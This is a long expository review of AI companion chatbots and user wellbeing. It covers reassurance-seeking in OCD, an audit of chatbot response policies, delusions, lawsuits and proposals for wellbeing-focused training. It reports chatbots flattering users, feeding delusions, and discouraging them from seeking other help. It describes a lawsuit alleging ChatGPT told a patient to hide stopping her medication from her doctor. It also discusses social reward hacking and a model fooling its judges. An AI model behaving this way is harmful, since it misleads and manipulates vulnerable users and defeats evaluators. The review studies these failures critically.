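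A companion can give reassurance at any hour, as often as the user asks for it. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), an exploratory study, found that people with OCD use AI for compulsions such as seeking reassurance, confessing and having decisions made for them. It predicts that this will make symptoms worse but did not measure whether it does. In *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person describes using ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years and writes, "An answer could reassure me while leaving me wanting another check".

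The analogy between chatbots and families is plausible but untested. Relatives can rearrange a household around someone's fears, whereas a chatbot can only talk. A relative may also lose patience and refuse, which could help by accident. The clinical findings concern anxiety disorders and OCD, so they may not carry over to grief, loneliness or a bad week at work. Researchers could test the analogy by randomly assigning people with OCD to one of two assistants and comparing their compulsions some months later. One assistant would answer every repeated question, and the other would answer once and then help the person wait.

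### Four ways to fail someone in distress

Accommodation is only one way a companion can fail a user. Suppose a student has stopped going to lectures because she is convinced that the other students laugh at her, and she tells her companion that she stayed in bed again today.

| Failure | Possible reply | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the distress | "Lazy day! Seen any good films?" | She learns that there is no point in mentioning it |
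| Soothing without addressing the problem | "That sounds so hard. Stay in and rest, I'm here." | She feels better and misses another lecture |
| Endorsing a false belief | "Of course they're laughing at you." | She has less reason to find out whether it is true |
| Keeping her from other help | "A counsellor won't understand you like I do." | Nobody else learns that she is in trouble |

A tester can tell from a single reading that a reply misses the user's distress. The tester needs to know the facts to recognise a false belief. Soothing is the hardest to judge, because the first soothing reply is often right and the harm comes from repeating it. The man in the 20-session example, who got reassurance about his debt while it grew, would have had no complaint about any single conversation. Discouraging users from seeking other help does the most damage, because a friend or a doctor might have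 corrected the other three mistakes.

### What the audit examined

Chu and colleagues wanted to estimate each chatbot's response policy, meaning the probability of each kind of reply given the kind of message the user has just sent. For example, a chatbot might respond to distressed messages with a question 50% of the time, advice 30% of the time and sympathy 20% of the time.

They used about 47,000 turns of conversation from two earlier studies. In the first, users of Replika and Character.AI donated their chats. After removing fictional role-play and very short exchanges, the team kept 47 Replika conversations and 98 from Character.AI. In the second, 110 participants talked every week for four weeks to GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with memory of earlier sessions and minimal instructions.

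The team sorted users' messages into five groups and the replies into seven. About 19% of the messages expressed distress with an outside cause, such as a bereavement or an unfair boss, and 5% expressed distress from within, such as hopelessness with no stated cause. Another 7% asked for help with a personal problem and 2% stated a belief about the world. The remaining two-thirds showed no vulnerability.

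| Kind of reply | Example or description | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, pushback or referral | suggesting a mental health professional | 2.1% |
| Relational caring | "I am right beside you in this" | 6.3% |
| Advice and practical support | suggesting a breathing exercise | 15.2% |
| Follow-up question | asking what brought the feelings on | 18.2% |
| Emotional validation | saying that it sounds exhausting | 10.6% |
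| Agreement with a belief | "You are absolutely right" | 1.9% |
| Other | small talk, role-play or a missed cue | 45.7% |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash assigned the labels, using up to four earlier turns as context. On a sample of 300 exchanges, it agreed with two members of the team about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa was 0.70 and 0.59 for the model with each member, and 0.66 between the members, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it identified only about a third of the replies that they counted as boundaries, pushback or referrals. If it missed the same proportion in the full set, the true share of such replies is closer to 6% than 2%.

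The scheme captures the four failures unevenly. "Other" includes replies that miss the distress, but it also includes a great deal of harmless small talk. Gemini had instructions to label a reply as validation if the chatbot sides with a user who complains about a partner, so much of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured would not count as agreement here. No label covers discouraging a user from seeking help, so a reply telling someone to say nothing to their doctor would probably count as advice.

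Chu and colleagues turned the labels into a policy using inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. The method then uses this reward to calculate *Q*, the long-run value of each reply *a* to each kind of message *s*, and makes the probability of the reply proportional to e^*Q*(*s*, *a*). A reply worth one point more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

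The inferred reward only summarises how a chatbot behaves. Chu and colleagues say it does not recover what the company trained for, so a finding that Replika "prefers" questions would not mean that anyone rewarded it for asking them. In most cases the method predicted replies about as well as simple counts did, and it helped mainly where the data were sparse.

### What the three chatbots did

When users asked for help, GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika all mostly gave advice, with no clear differences between them. They differed more when users spoke from within their distress. GPT-4.1 then gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant kind of reply, but it validated feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1 and gave replies classed as "other" 17 points more often. Its conversations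 involved 112 different characters, so its average may not describe any one of them.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its probability of asking a question fell by 6.5 percentage points a week after distress with an outside cause. After distress from within, it fell by 8.3 points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to set boundaries, push back or make referrals after distress from within, by 3.7 points a week. Chu and colleagues relabelled these replies across all GPT-4.1 conversations and found that boundaries made up 55% of the overall increase, referrals 37% and real challenges to what the user had said only 8%. Those shares are rough because the first week had just 21 such replies.

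The team repeated the analysis with raw frequencies. The fall in questions still appeared for distress with an outside cause. For distress with an internal cause, where the first analysis had found the larger fall, questions also fell, but the trend could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

Chu and colleagues interpret the fall as gradual disengagement. They checked that the mix of users' messages had not changed, so a shift in that mix does not explain the fall. But this version of GPT-4.1 had access to earlier sessions, so it may have had less need to ask about things users had already told it. Comparing the model with a version that had no memory would help to distinguish this explanation from disengagement.

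The audit also compared groups of users. After distress with an external cause, GPT-4.1 asked questions 27 points less often when users had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. After distress with an internal cause, Replika asked its own high-scoring users questions 26 points more often. Chu and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. Only five group differences passed their strictest test, and all five concerned the topic of conversation, not the user's mental health or attachment.

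Replika gave advice 28 points more often to strongly attached users whose distress had an external cause, and Chu and colleagues describe this as accommodating them, whatever the advice was. In the clinical sense, whether advice counts as accommodation depends on what it recommends. "Email your lecturer and go tomorrow" helps the student face her fear, while "skip the lecture and read the slides" helps her avoid it.

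The paper concludes that none of the three chatbots keeps its engagement steady where users are most vulnerable. Only GPT-4.1 had weekly data, so the audit can't show whether Replika or Character.AI drift. The comparison between chatbots also mixes two kinds of participant, since some people chose which chats to donate and others took part in scheduled sessions. Nobody measured whether users felt better or worse afterwards. The audit is good evidence that GPT-4.1's replies changed over a month of use, but it doesn't show that any chatbot prolonged anyone's distress.

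### Audits with prepared messages

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Most audits of how chatbots respond to such users rely on messages that researchers write in advance. Adrian Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) sent general-purpose models single messages that disclosed a crisis. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested models as therapists and found that the models expressed stigma towards some conditions and sometimes encouraged delusions. Till Scholich and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with human therapists and found that the chatbots validated feelings well but asked too few questions.

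The last result fits what GPT-4.1 did by its fourth week, though asking too little from the start is a different fault from asking less over time. Giving every model the same prepared messages makes the comparison between them fair, but it can't reveal a change over weeks.

Per-message success rates can make a model look safer than it is for the people who rely on it most. Suppose a model handles 99 of 100 crisis messages well. Someone who sends it 50 of them over a few months has a 39% chance of at least one bad reply (1 − 0.99^50), if the failures are independent. If the failures depend on something in the user's history, the risk could be much higher for some users and close to zero for others.

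### Conversations that feed a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The popular term "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis.

The suspected mechanism is a feedback loop. A man mentions that his neighbours may be watching him, and the companion asks what he has noticed and tells him it is significant. He comes back with more observations and more confidence, and the companion, which now has a record of the earlier conversation, treats the surveillance as fact. A friend would probably have expressed doubt by this point.

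Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 whose psychosis-like symptoms were tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with existing vulnerabilities. Such reports show that these symptoms and long chatbot use occur together, but not how often or which came first. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep little and withdraw from other people, which leaves more time for a chatbot.

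The audit adds little here because statements of belief were its rarest kind of message, and most people who state a belief about the world are not deluded. GPT-4.1 agreed with users several times as often after such statements as after other messages, but it still most often responded with a question.

A companion can respond to a delusion without agreeing or arguing. It can acknowledge the user's fear by saying, "That sounds frightening. How have you been sleeping?" and then encourage them to talk to someone they trust. A model trained on user approval would have trouble learning to do this, because the user would probably rate agreement higher.

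### Allegations in court

The best-known case against a companion company began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the suit alleged that Sewell felt he had fallen in love with one of the app's characters, and that the company neither told his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Character.AI has said it takes safety seriously, and it has introduced limits for minors.

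In 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, in states including Florida, where Garcia lives, which would leave the allegations untested at trial. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. State attorneys general asked the judge to delay a hearing on two sales worth $44.7 million by a week, Geoghegan reported on 3 December in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026). More than 20 states want any sale to include safeguards for children and for private chats, according to WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Without such safeguards, a buyer could obtain what users confided in distress.

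A lawsuit against OpenAI concerns reassurance more directly. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' allegations that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine without a doctor's approval, told her not to mention it at an appointment, and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed the withdrawal. According to Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), a Swedish report, the New York Times examined more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT and counted at least 158 occasions on which she expressed worry. In one reply, ChatGPT told her she had absolutely no reason to worry.

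If these accounts are accurate, three of the four failures occurred together. ChatGPT repeatedly soothed her, which gave her less reason to ring her doctor. It also supported a false belief about what her symptoms meant and steered her away from the people who could have corrected it.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn. Her parents' claims are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. The case is now grouped with other Californian suits over ChatGPT before a single judge in San Francisco.

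Other plaintiffs claim that OpenAI put engagement before safety. Eight US states sued the company on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A complaint over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT is designed to maximise engagement (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). Two further plaintiffs allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with AI-induced psychosis.

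Neither chat logs nor the audit of farewells can settle the claim about engagement. The company's training and testing records could still come out in the lawsuits, because each side usually has to hand over relevant documents before trial.

### Benefits, and the limits of questions and referrals

Some people say a chatbot helped them through bad moments. *Can I Trust My Body?* describes its writer at first searching for serious illnesses during panic attacks, and later recognising the symptoms more calmly and getting on with things. The writer also credits other support, including encouragement from bandmates, and can't say whether the habit of checking stopped.

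Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a companion designed to help them manage emotions. Over 14 days and 1,093 sessions, participants felt more positive after guided conversations and calmer after sessions they began anxious. They rated the conversations as more helpful over time. The study had no comparison group without the companion, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since people tend to report a bad moment near its worst.

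Randomised trials give firmer support for a short-term benefit. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials, which found that AI support reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks at most, so a lasting benefit could have gone undetected.

Referring every distressed user to a professional would not be a safe alternative. A woman who tells her companion something she has never told anyone, and receives only a helpline number, may conclude that telling was a mistake. Chu and colleagues cite research by Benjamin Kaveladze and colleagues (2026) which found that replies heavy with referrals reduce people's motivation to seek help. Chu and colleagues' own labels don't distinguish cold referrals from kind ones, because they counted any reply that suggested a crisis line as a referral,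 whatever else it contained.

Questions can also do harm. Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as the replies most likely to keep users thinking actively about a problem instead of ruminating, which means going over their distress and its causes without making progress. But "Do you know what brought those feelings on?" can start someone ruminating if a companion asks it every night. A fall in the number of questions could therefore be good or bad for users, even if the count is accurate. The audit would have to separate questions that help the user make progress, such as "What would make tomorrow's lecture easier?", from those that prompt more rumination.

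### A bad day and a bad month

Comfort is enough for a man whose presentation went badly, because the problem will go away by itself. He mostly needs someone to listen. A good companion acknowledges that it was embarrassing, perhaps asks one question, and then helps him plan an apology or talks about football, whichever he prefers. Giving him a helpline number would be absurd, and so would asking every evening for a week whether he still feels bad.

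Persistent distress calls for a change of approach, but a companion cannot recognise it from a single evening's "I feel low". Suppose one user feels low on one evening in seven and another on five in seven. If evenings are independent, the first has about a 4% chance of five or more low evenings in two weeks, and the second is almost certain to have that many. In practice low evenings cluster, so the first user's chance would be somewhat higher. A companion that remembers two weeks of conversations can therefore tell most such users apart, but it has to store sensitive records to do so, and it will miss anyone who divides these conversations among several apps.

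Once the companion notices the pattern, it could say so and ask about sleep, work and safety. Quan and colleagues point out that a recurring concern may need reassurance at first and practical help later. For the student who stays in bed, that might mean drafting a message to a friend who could walk to the lecture with her, and asking the next day how it went. If she needs a counsellor, the companion can help her find one and keep talking with her while she decides. Someone who repeats the same anxious question needs different help. The companion can remind her that she has already had an answer and help her wait until the urge to ask again passes.

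A companion should respond the first time a user mentions suicide or immediate danger, without waiting for a pattern to emerge. It should ask about the danger directly and give the user a way to reach a person. Some laws now require companies to plan for this.

*Can I Trust My Body?* proposes "Closure" as a design aim, meaning that the companion helps people stop repeatedly checking or asking for reassurance. A developer who adopted it would have to track whether users checked less in later episodes and got on with their day. Fewer messages about a worry can be a good result, but users who have given up on the companion also send fewer messages, so the developer would have to ask users why they were writing less.

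## Proposals for a wider wellbeing objective

Helping people stop checking their symptoms is a wellbeing goal for one kind of problem. Anderson and colleagues argue more generally, in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that companies providing large language models should offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to turn it on.

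Ordinary preference training would remain the default, including for coding, summaries and search. The new mode would be for relationships, moral decisions, habits and long-term goals. The paper reports no trial of this mode, so its argument depends on the faults of current training and on whether the new mode would work.

### When, who and how

Any objective for an assistant involves three choices, and Anderson and colleagues think companies now make them by default.

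"When" refers to the time horizon. A wellbeing mode would count later outcomes, such as clearer thinking and less regret, instead of the user's opinion of the response at the end of the turn.

"Who" refers to the people whose interests count. Companies mostly measure each user's satisfaction separately. If a brother and sister each ask the same companion about their quarrel, and it tells each of them that the other is at fault, both may give it the highest rating. A wellbeing mode would limit harm to other people and protect the facts people need to share. Its developer would also check whether it affirms some groups of users and challenges others.

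"How" refers to the assistant's role. Most assistants do what the user asks unless a safety rule prevents it. Anderson and colleagues would let the user pick from three roles. For example, a woman who asks what to text a man who has not replied for two days could choose which role the assistant takes.

| Role | What it offers | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | "do it" | writes the message |
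| Collaborator | "think with me" | goes through what his silence might mean and what she wants from him |
| Coach | "challenge me" | points out that her last three messages got no answer, and asks what she would tell a friend |

A coach that disagrees with her has to give a brief reason, based on the evidence or on goals she has stated. She can overrule it or switch roles.

The right role can change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of a chatbot that carried on as an enthusiastic collaborator when users told it they were distressed, losing sleep or unsure what was happening to them. They want the system to look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It would first slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. Stronger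 suggestions and outside help would come later.

A company could try to do all this with a menu and written instructions. Anderson and colleagues argue that instructions will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. Two earlier results support this. In tests before the British trials, simulated users could talk a model out of a manner set by instructions, but not out of one that researchers had built in with a steering vector. When researchers told eight recent models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic but also colder. Neither result shows that training for wellbeing would avoid this coldness.

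### Weeks of reassurance about a romance

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Repeating it for weeks can lead the person to put off looking honestly at the relationship, but no test that scores one reply at a time will penalise this. Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals that could, though the better ones require more resources.

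The easiest proposal to implement is to score each reply on a set of markers. Psychologists have linked certain habits of mind to wellbeing, so a developer could check whether a reply encourages them. The markers include whether the reply helps the user live with not knowing instead of settling the question too early, invites them to consider the other person's point of view, and supports them without endorsing their version of events. For example, "He may be busy, or he may be less keen than you are, and we can't tell yet" would score well.

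These markers are still proxies, and Anderson and colleagues say researchers would have to validate them against outcomes that matter. A companion could learn to end every reply with "How might he see it?", even when the user's partner has just hit her.

The second signal comes from a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out. The developer trains it on past conversations with known outcomes, then gives each new reply credit for the change in the prediction, a method called potential-based shaping.

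Suppose the outcome is 1 if the user says a month later that the conversation helped her see her situation clearly, and 0 if not. The prediction starts at 0.40 and moves to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70 after three replies, so the replies receive rewards of +0.15, −0.05 and +0.20. When she says it helped, the final step adds 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The total is 0.60, which equals the real outcome minus the first prediction. The companion can't influence a prediction made before it has said anything, so this reward favours the same behaviour as rewarding the outcome alone, but it gives training a signal after every reply.

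That guarantee holds only if the developer collects the real outcome. If the developer saves money by stopping at the last prediction, the companion earns 0.30 for anything that raises the prediction, including phrases that only fool the predicting model. Echo-N1 fooled its judges this way. Shaping also doesn't determine which outcome to reward, as Anderson and colleagues point out.

The signal that is slowest to collect compares whole series of conversations. Training would favour series that end in greater clarity or less regret over those that end with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The developer doesn't have to work out which reply helped, but has to wait weeks for each label, whereas ordinary preference labels take seconds.

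The comparison is also less controlled. A rater normally sees two replies to the same message, but we can't see how a user's month would have gone if the companion had replied differently. If one woman's date calls back and another's does not, the first will probably have fewer regrets whatever the companion said. The developer could randomly assign users to two versions of the companion and compare the averages. This would show which version did better, but it wouldn't identify which conversations to learn from.

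Anderson and colleagues would begin with voluntary surveys days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers to evaluate the mode, and would train on them only after validating them. The surveys could include existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the particular decision the user faced.

### When the companion changes what people want

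A survey a month later relies on users still being able to judge the companion independently. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) doubt that they can in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Alignment researchers usually treat a person's goals as fixed and the person's feedback as a separate check on whether the system meets them. In a long relationship, the companion can influence both the goals and the feedback. Socioaffective alignment means fitting a system to people's goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

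Kirk and colleagues call the main danger "social reward hacking". Ordinary reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designer did not intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In the social version, a system uses emotional cues to shape what users want or how they see things, even if nobody intended it to. This leads to longer conversations or better ratings but harms the users' wellbeing.

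They describe three conflicts within a person, each linked to a basic psychological need:

- Competence is the experience of mastering something. A companion that writes every difficult email for a man saves him trouble today but may leave him unable to write one himself. The developer could add some friction, for example by having the companion ask for his draft first.
- Autonomy means making choices that are one's own. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so the same suggestion may carry more weight after six months than on the first day.
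- Relatedness is the sense of belonging with others. A companion can meet some of this need, but someone who gets used to a partner that never requires compromise may find other people harder to live with.

These conflicts complicate the wellbeing mode. A user may choose the coach freely in January, but by June the coach has helped to form the preferences that keep him using it. Kirk and colleagues suggest showing users patterns in the relationship that they would reject if they noticed them. For example, the coach could tell him, "You have asked me about every message you sent your sister this month."

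### Flourishing as a goal

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, raise a different concern, that most safety work prevents particular harms, such as abusive language or help with weapons, but a companion could obey every prohibition and still leave its users slightly worse off after years of use. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants developers to support human flourishing as well. They take flourishing to be a life that goes well in many respects, including health, meaning, character and close relationships.

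They suggest that a positive goal might also steer models away from faults such as sycophancy, so that developers would not need a new rule for each one. Their support for this hypothesis is an analogy with psychology, where work on people's strengths has also reduced psychiatric symptoms. They concede that preventing harm has a practical advantage, because people agree more easily on what a system should not do than on what a good life is.

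Their most useful idea for companions is the distinction between a scaffold, which helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone, and a crutch, which only helps them finish it. Suppose a man dreads phone calls. One companion scripts every call for him. Another scripts the first, gives him notes for the fifth and only wishes him luck before the tenth. Both get him through his calls, but only the second reduces his need for help. A developer could measure this within weeks by recording how much help he needs for each call. The developer would also have to count the calls, because he would need no help if he stopped making them.

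Laukkonen and colleagues would also look for early changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, which might predict later wellbeing. In training, they favour separate reward models for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The developer must then decide how to combine the scores.

### Adding up goals or setting limits

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) use two methods that can give opposite answers. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and calculate the total as a weighted sum, *F* = *w*₁*P*₁ + … + *w*₆*P*₆, where each *P* is the score on one dimension and the weights add up to 1. They also suggest training AI on a reward *R* = αΠ + β*F*, where Π is an existing aim such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights.

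In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one term makes up for any loss in another. If the weights α and β are equal, an 11-point rise in engagement outweighs a 10-point fall in flourishing.

Ruan and colleagues therefore add conditions that no gain can offset. Normally, an organisation should expand its use of a system only if:

- the overall benefit is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise;
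- no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold;
- no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights and measures;
- no feasible alternative does better.

Ruan and colleagues invent an example in which a firm's AI system raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but staff lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the system despite these gains. They also warn against maximising their score as a reward that overrides people's rights, which is hard to reconcile with their formula for *R*.

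Developers of AI companions face the same choice. Suppose a developer compares three versions of a companion for a man who finds decisions stressful. For each version, the developer scores his mood and his autonomy (how much he runs his own life) from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented. The geometric mean is the square root of mood times autonomy.

| Version | Mood | Autonomy | Weighted sum (60% mood, 40% autonomy) | Geometric mean | Autonomy of at least 60? |
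|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes his decisions for him | 95 | 30 | 69 | 53.4 | no |
| Helps him decide | 70 | 65 | 68 | 67.5 | yes |
| Leaves all decisions to him | 50 | 80 | 62 | 63.2 | yes |

The companion that runs his life has the higher weighted sum because his excellent mood outweighs his lost autonomy. If the developer instead maximises mood but requires an autonomy score of at least 60, the second version wins because the first falls below that minimum.

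Changing the weights would not have the same effect as a limit. Equal weights would favour the second version here, 67.5 to 62.5, but a version with a mood score of 98 and an autonomy score of 48 would then beat it with 73. The geometric mean penalises low scores more, and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests models' answers, uses it so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. But the version with a mood score of 98 would still win under the geometric mean, with 68.6.

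One way to train with a limit is to subtract a penalty from the score for every point below the limit, and to keep raising the penalty until the companion meets it. The first version falls 30 points short, so its score is 95 − 30λ, where λ is the penalty per point. Once λ passes about 0.83, the first version scores lower than the second.

Limits have faults too. Autonomy above 60 makes no difference, so a version with a mood of 71 and an autonomy of 60 would beat the one that helps him decide. Training will tend to push the companion towards the limit, where a small measurement error could leave users below it. A limit on the average also doesn't protect individual users. If 98 users have an autonomy of 66 and two have 10, the average is 64.9 and the companion passes. Those two could be the susceptible users whom Williams and colleagues' models learned to single out. Ruan and colleagues'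 condition about affected groups would help only if someone had identified those users as a group.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI says in a part headed "No other objectives" that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

The word "non-beneficial" still allows OpenAI to aim for longer use, as long as it benefits people. The promise therefore depends on how OpenAI distinguishes beneficial use from non-beneficial use, which total usage can't show. The promise also concerns how OpenAI optimises replies, so it may not cover how the company chooses between finished versions of a model. In 2025 OpenAI still judged A/B tests partly by usage patterns.

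A company that builds a companion on one of OpenAI's models may have different aims from OpenAI. The Model Spec includes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The outcome of such a conflict matters more to the companion's users than OpenAI's intentions do.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends them to have. Anthropic thinks that explaining its reasons makes the models more likely to acquire good values, but warns that their replies may not always match the document.

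Anderson and colleagues want each provider to disclose whether a mode optimises for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want providers to repeat the same tests after every major update and publish any change in how readily the model agrees or disagrees with users. Outsiders could then compare the results with what the company had promised.

The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on written principles alone. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw. In September 2026, researchers found that eight models, including recent ones from both companies, were often sycophantic under ordinary instructions.

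The Flourishing AI Benchmark is broader, with seven dimensions that include relationships, health, finances and faith. According to Ruan and colleagues, the 28 models in its first test scored lowest on faith, character and meaning. But Laukkonen and colleagues note that current tests of this kind mostly score answers to single questions. A model could therefore score well on a question about friendship even if its user, over six months, began spending evenings with it instead of with friends.

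Only studies that follow people over time can detect that. Ruan and colleagues want randomised trials with a control group that doesn't use AI, which the British trials lacked. They also want measures beyond loneliness. Someone may feel no lonelier than before while spending less time with relatives and having fewer people to call when ill.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

A companion that sometimes refuses to please its user can be accused of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues compare such a companion to a parent who does not give in to every request for sweets, a therapist who questions a client's story and a mentor who criticises bad ideas. The parent is a poor model for how to treat adults. Criticism from a therapist or mentor is acceptable because clients and protégés can choose their advisers and leave them.

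Laukkonen and colleagues also make the user's choice central. In what they call consented guidance, users authorise a system to help them act in line with goals they hold on reflection. If someone else sets or enforces those goals, the guidance becomes "technocratic imposition". They add that people who want a system that only follows instructions should be able to have one.

Consent is harder to interpret when people change their minds. Suppose a man tells his companion on Sunday to stop him from texting his former girlfriend, then asks for help texting her at 1 a.m. on Friday. If he can switch to the concierge at once, the coach fails him when he most needs it, but if he can't, a company is overruling an adult. Anderson and colleagues would let him override the coach. A possible compromise is for him to agree in advance that a change of role takes effect the next morning, though he could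 still write the text himself.

An optional mode also tends to reach people who already want criticism. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and many thought it was objective, so they would have had little reason to switch. Making the wellbeing mode the default would reach more people, but the company would be choosing for users who had never thought about it. Many users would object to a default that tried to improve their character, though few would object to one that stopped a companion from reinforcing delusions. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels steer people even when they can choose freely, and want someone to audit these too.

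Even users who choose the mode will disagree about what it should promote. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Confucian thinkers emphasise harmony and duty within relationships, Buddhists emphasise freedom from craving, and existentialists emphasise making one's own life. If a woman left a job abroad to look after her father, her score would fall on a measure of independence but rise on a measure of family ties. The Flourishing AI Benchmark has a similar problem, because a low score for faith may matter to a believer and be irrelevant to an atheist.

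Laukkonen and colleagues propose that developers build broadly acceptable models that communities could adapt, with many bodies overseeing them instead of one. They want both individuals and communities to decide what a system should pursue, but these can disagree. A gay teenager in a strict congregation may need a companion that does not share the congregation's values. Developers often use another language model to judge whether replies follow a set of principles. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that when the principles conflict, this second model becomes a moral arbiter that nobody can inspect.

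### Measuring outcomes without watching people

To learn how someone's month went, a company has to contact them later and link their answers to what they confided. To look for lost sleep or growing dependence, it has to analyse private conversations continuously. Ruan and colleagues would also combine surveys with records such as healthcare use and workplace data. If the company is sold or fails, a buyer may acquire those records.

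Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-up should be voluntary, collect as little as possible and protect privacy. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits this. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but a record of someone's regrets is still just as sensitive.

Voluntary answers are also biased. Suppose a companion helps 600 of 1,000 users, and the survey is answered by half of the users it helped but only a fifth of the others. The company receives 300 good reports and 80 bad ones, so the success rate looks like 79% when it is 60%. A smaller panel of volunteers, paid to answer every month, would give better evidence, and the company wouldn't need to track everyone else.

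A companion may also raise a user's wellbeing score without helping them. If the score measures progress towards goals, the companion can persuade the user to choose easier ones. If it measures regret, the companion can convince them that nothing they did would have made any difference. If it measures life satisfaction, the companion can teach them to expect less, although that is sometimes good advice. These are all possible cases of social reward hacking, and they would appear as improvements on a questionnaire.

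People can also compensate for a bad system. In 2008 Catherine Smith and Paul Kantor compared a search engine with versions they had deliberately made worse. Users succeeded just as often with the worse versions because they changed how they searched. Similarly, users of a poor companion might do well because they have learned to take their real problems elsewhere.

A developer can make an objective harder to game by keeping some measures out of training and using them only as a check. Measures that don't depend on the user's opinion help most. For example, the developer could check whether a man who wanted to see his brother visited him. Even these measures need interpretation. Ruan and colleagues note, for example, that greater use of support services can mean that people are getting worse or that help has become easier to reach.

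### Who would pay for it?

A wellbeing mode that works may reduce use, so a company paid by the month or minute has little reason to build a good one. It might still offer the mode and advertise it widely to help its reputation, while earning its money from the default mode. Disclosure would help customers and auditors notice this, but it would not change what the company earns.

Ruan and colleagues try to show AI investors the benefit with a measure called Return on Flourishing, which is the improvement in flourishing divided by the cost. Their formula subtracts the earlier score from the later one, but people often start using a companion at a low point and would have improved anyway. If users gain 5 points and similar people without the companion gain 4, only 1 point should count, as Ruan and colleagues' own insistence on comparison implies. A ratio can also give a weaker product a higher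 score. A companion that costs £5 per user and raises flourishing by 1 point returns 0.2 points per pound, twice as much as one that costs £20 and raises it by 2.

They also cite research that associates wellbeing with productivity and income. This could give an employer or insurer a financial incentive to provide a companion that helps people, an incentive that a firm selling minutes of conversation lacks. But an employer may care more about a quick return to work than about whether the job is making the person ill, and few users would want their manager to pay for the companion they complain to about work. A body independent of the employer would need to control the companion's data and objective.

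### Changing a companion that people love

Suppose a company makes its companion stop saying how much it missed the user and start asking about his friends. A user who has talked to it every night for two years may feel that he has lost a partner. Ruan and colleagues quote James Muldoon and Jul Parke, who write that heavily dependent users might experience an update as a "traumatic event" akin to "losing a loved one".

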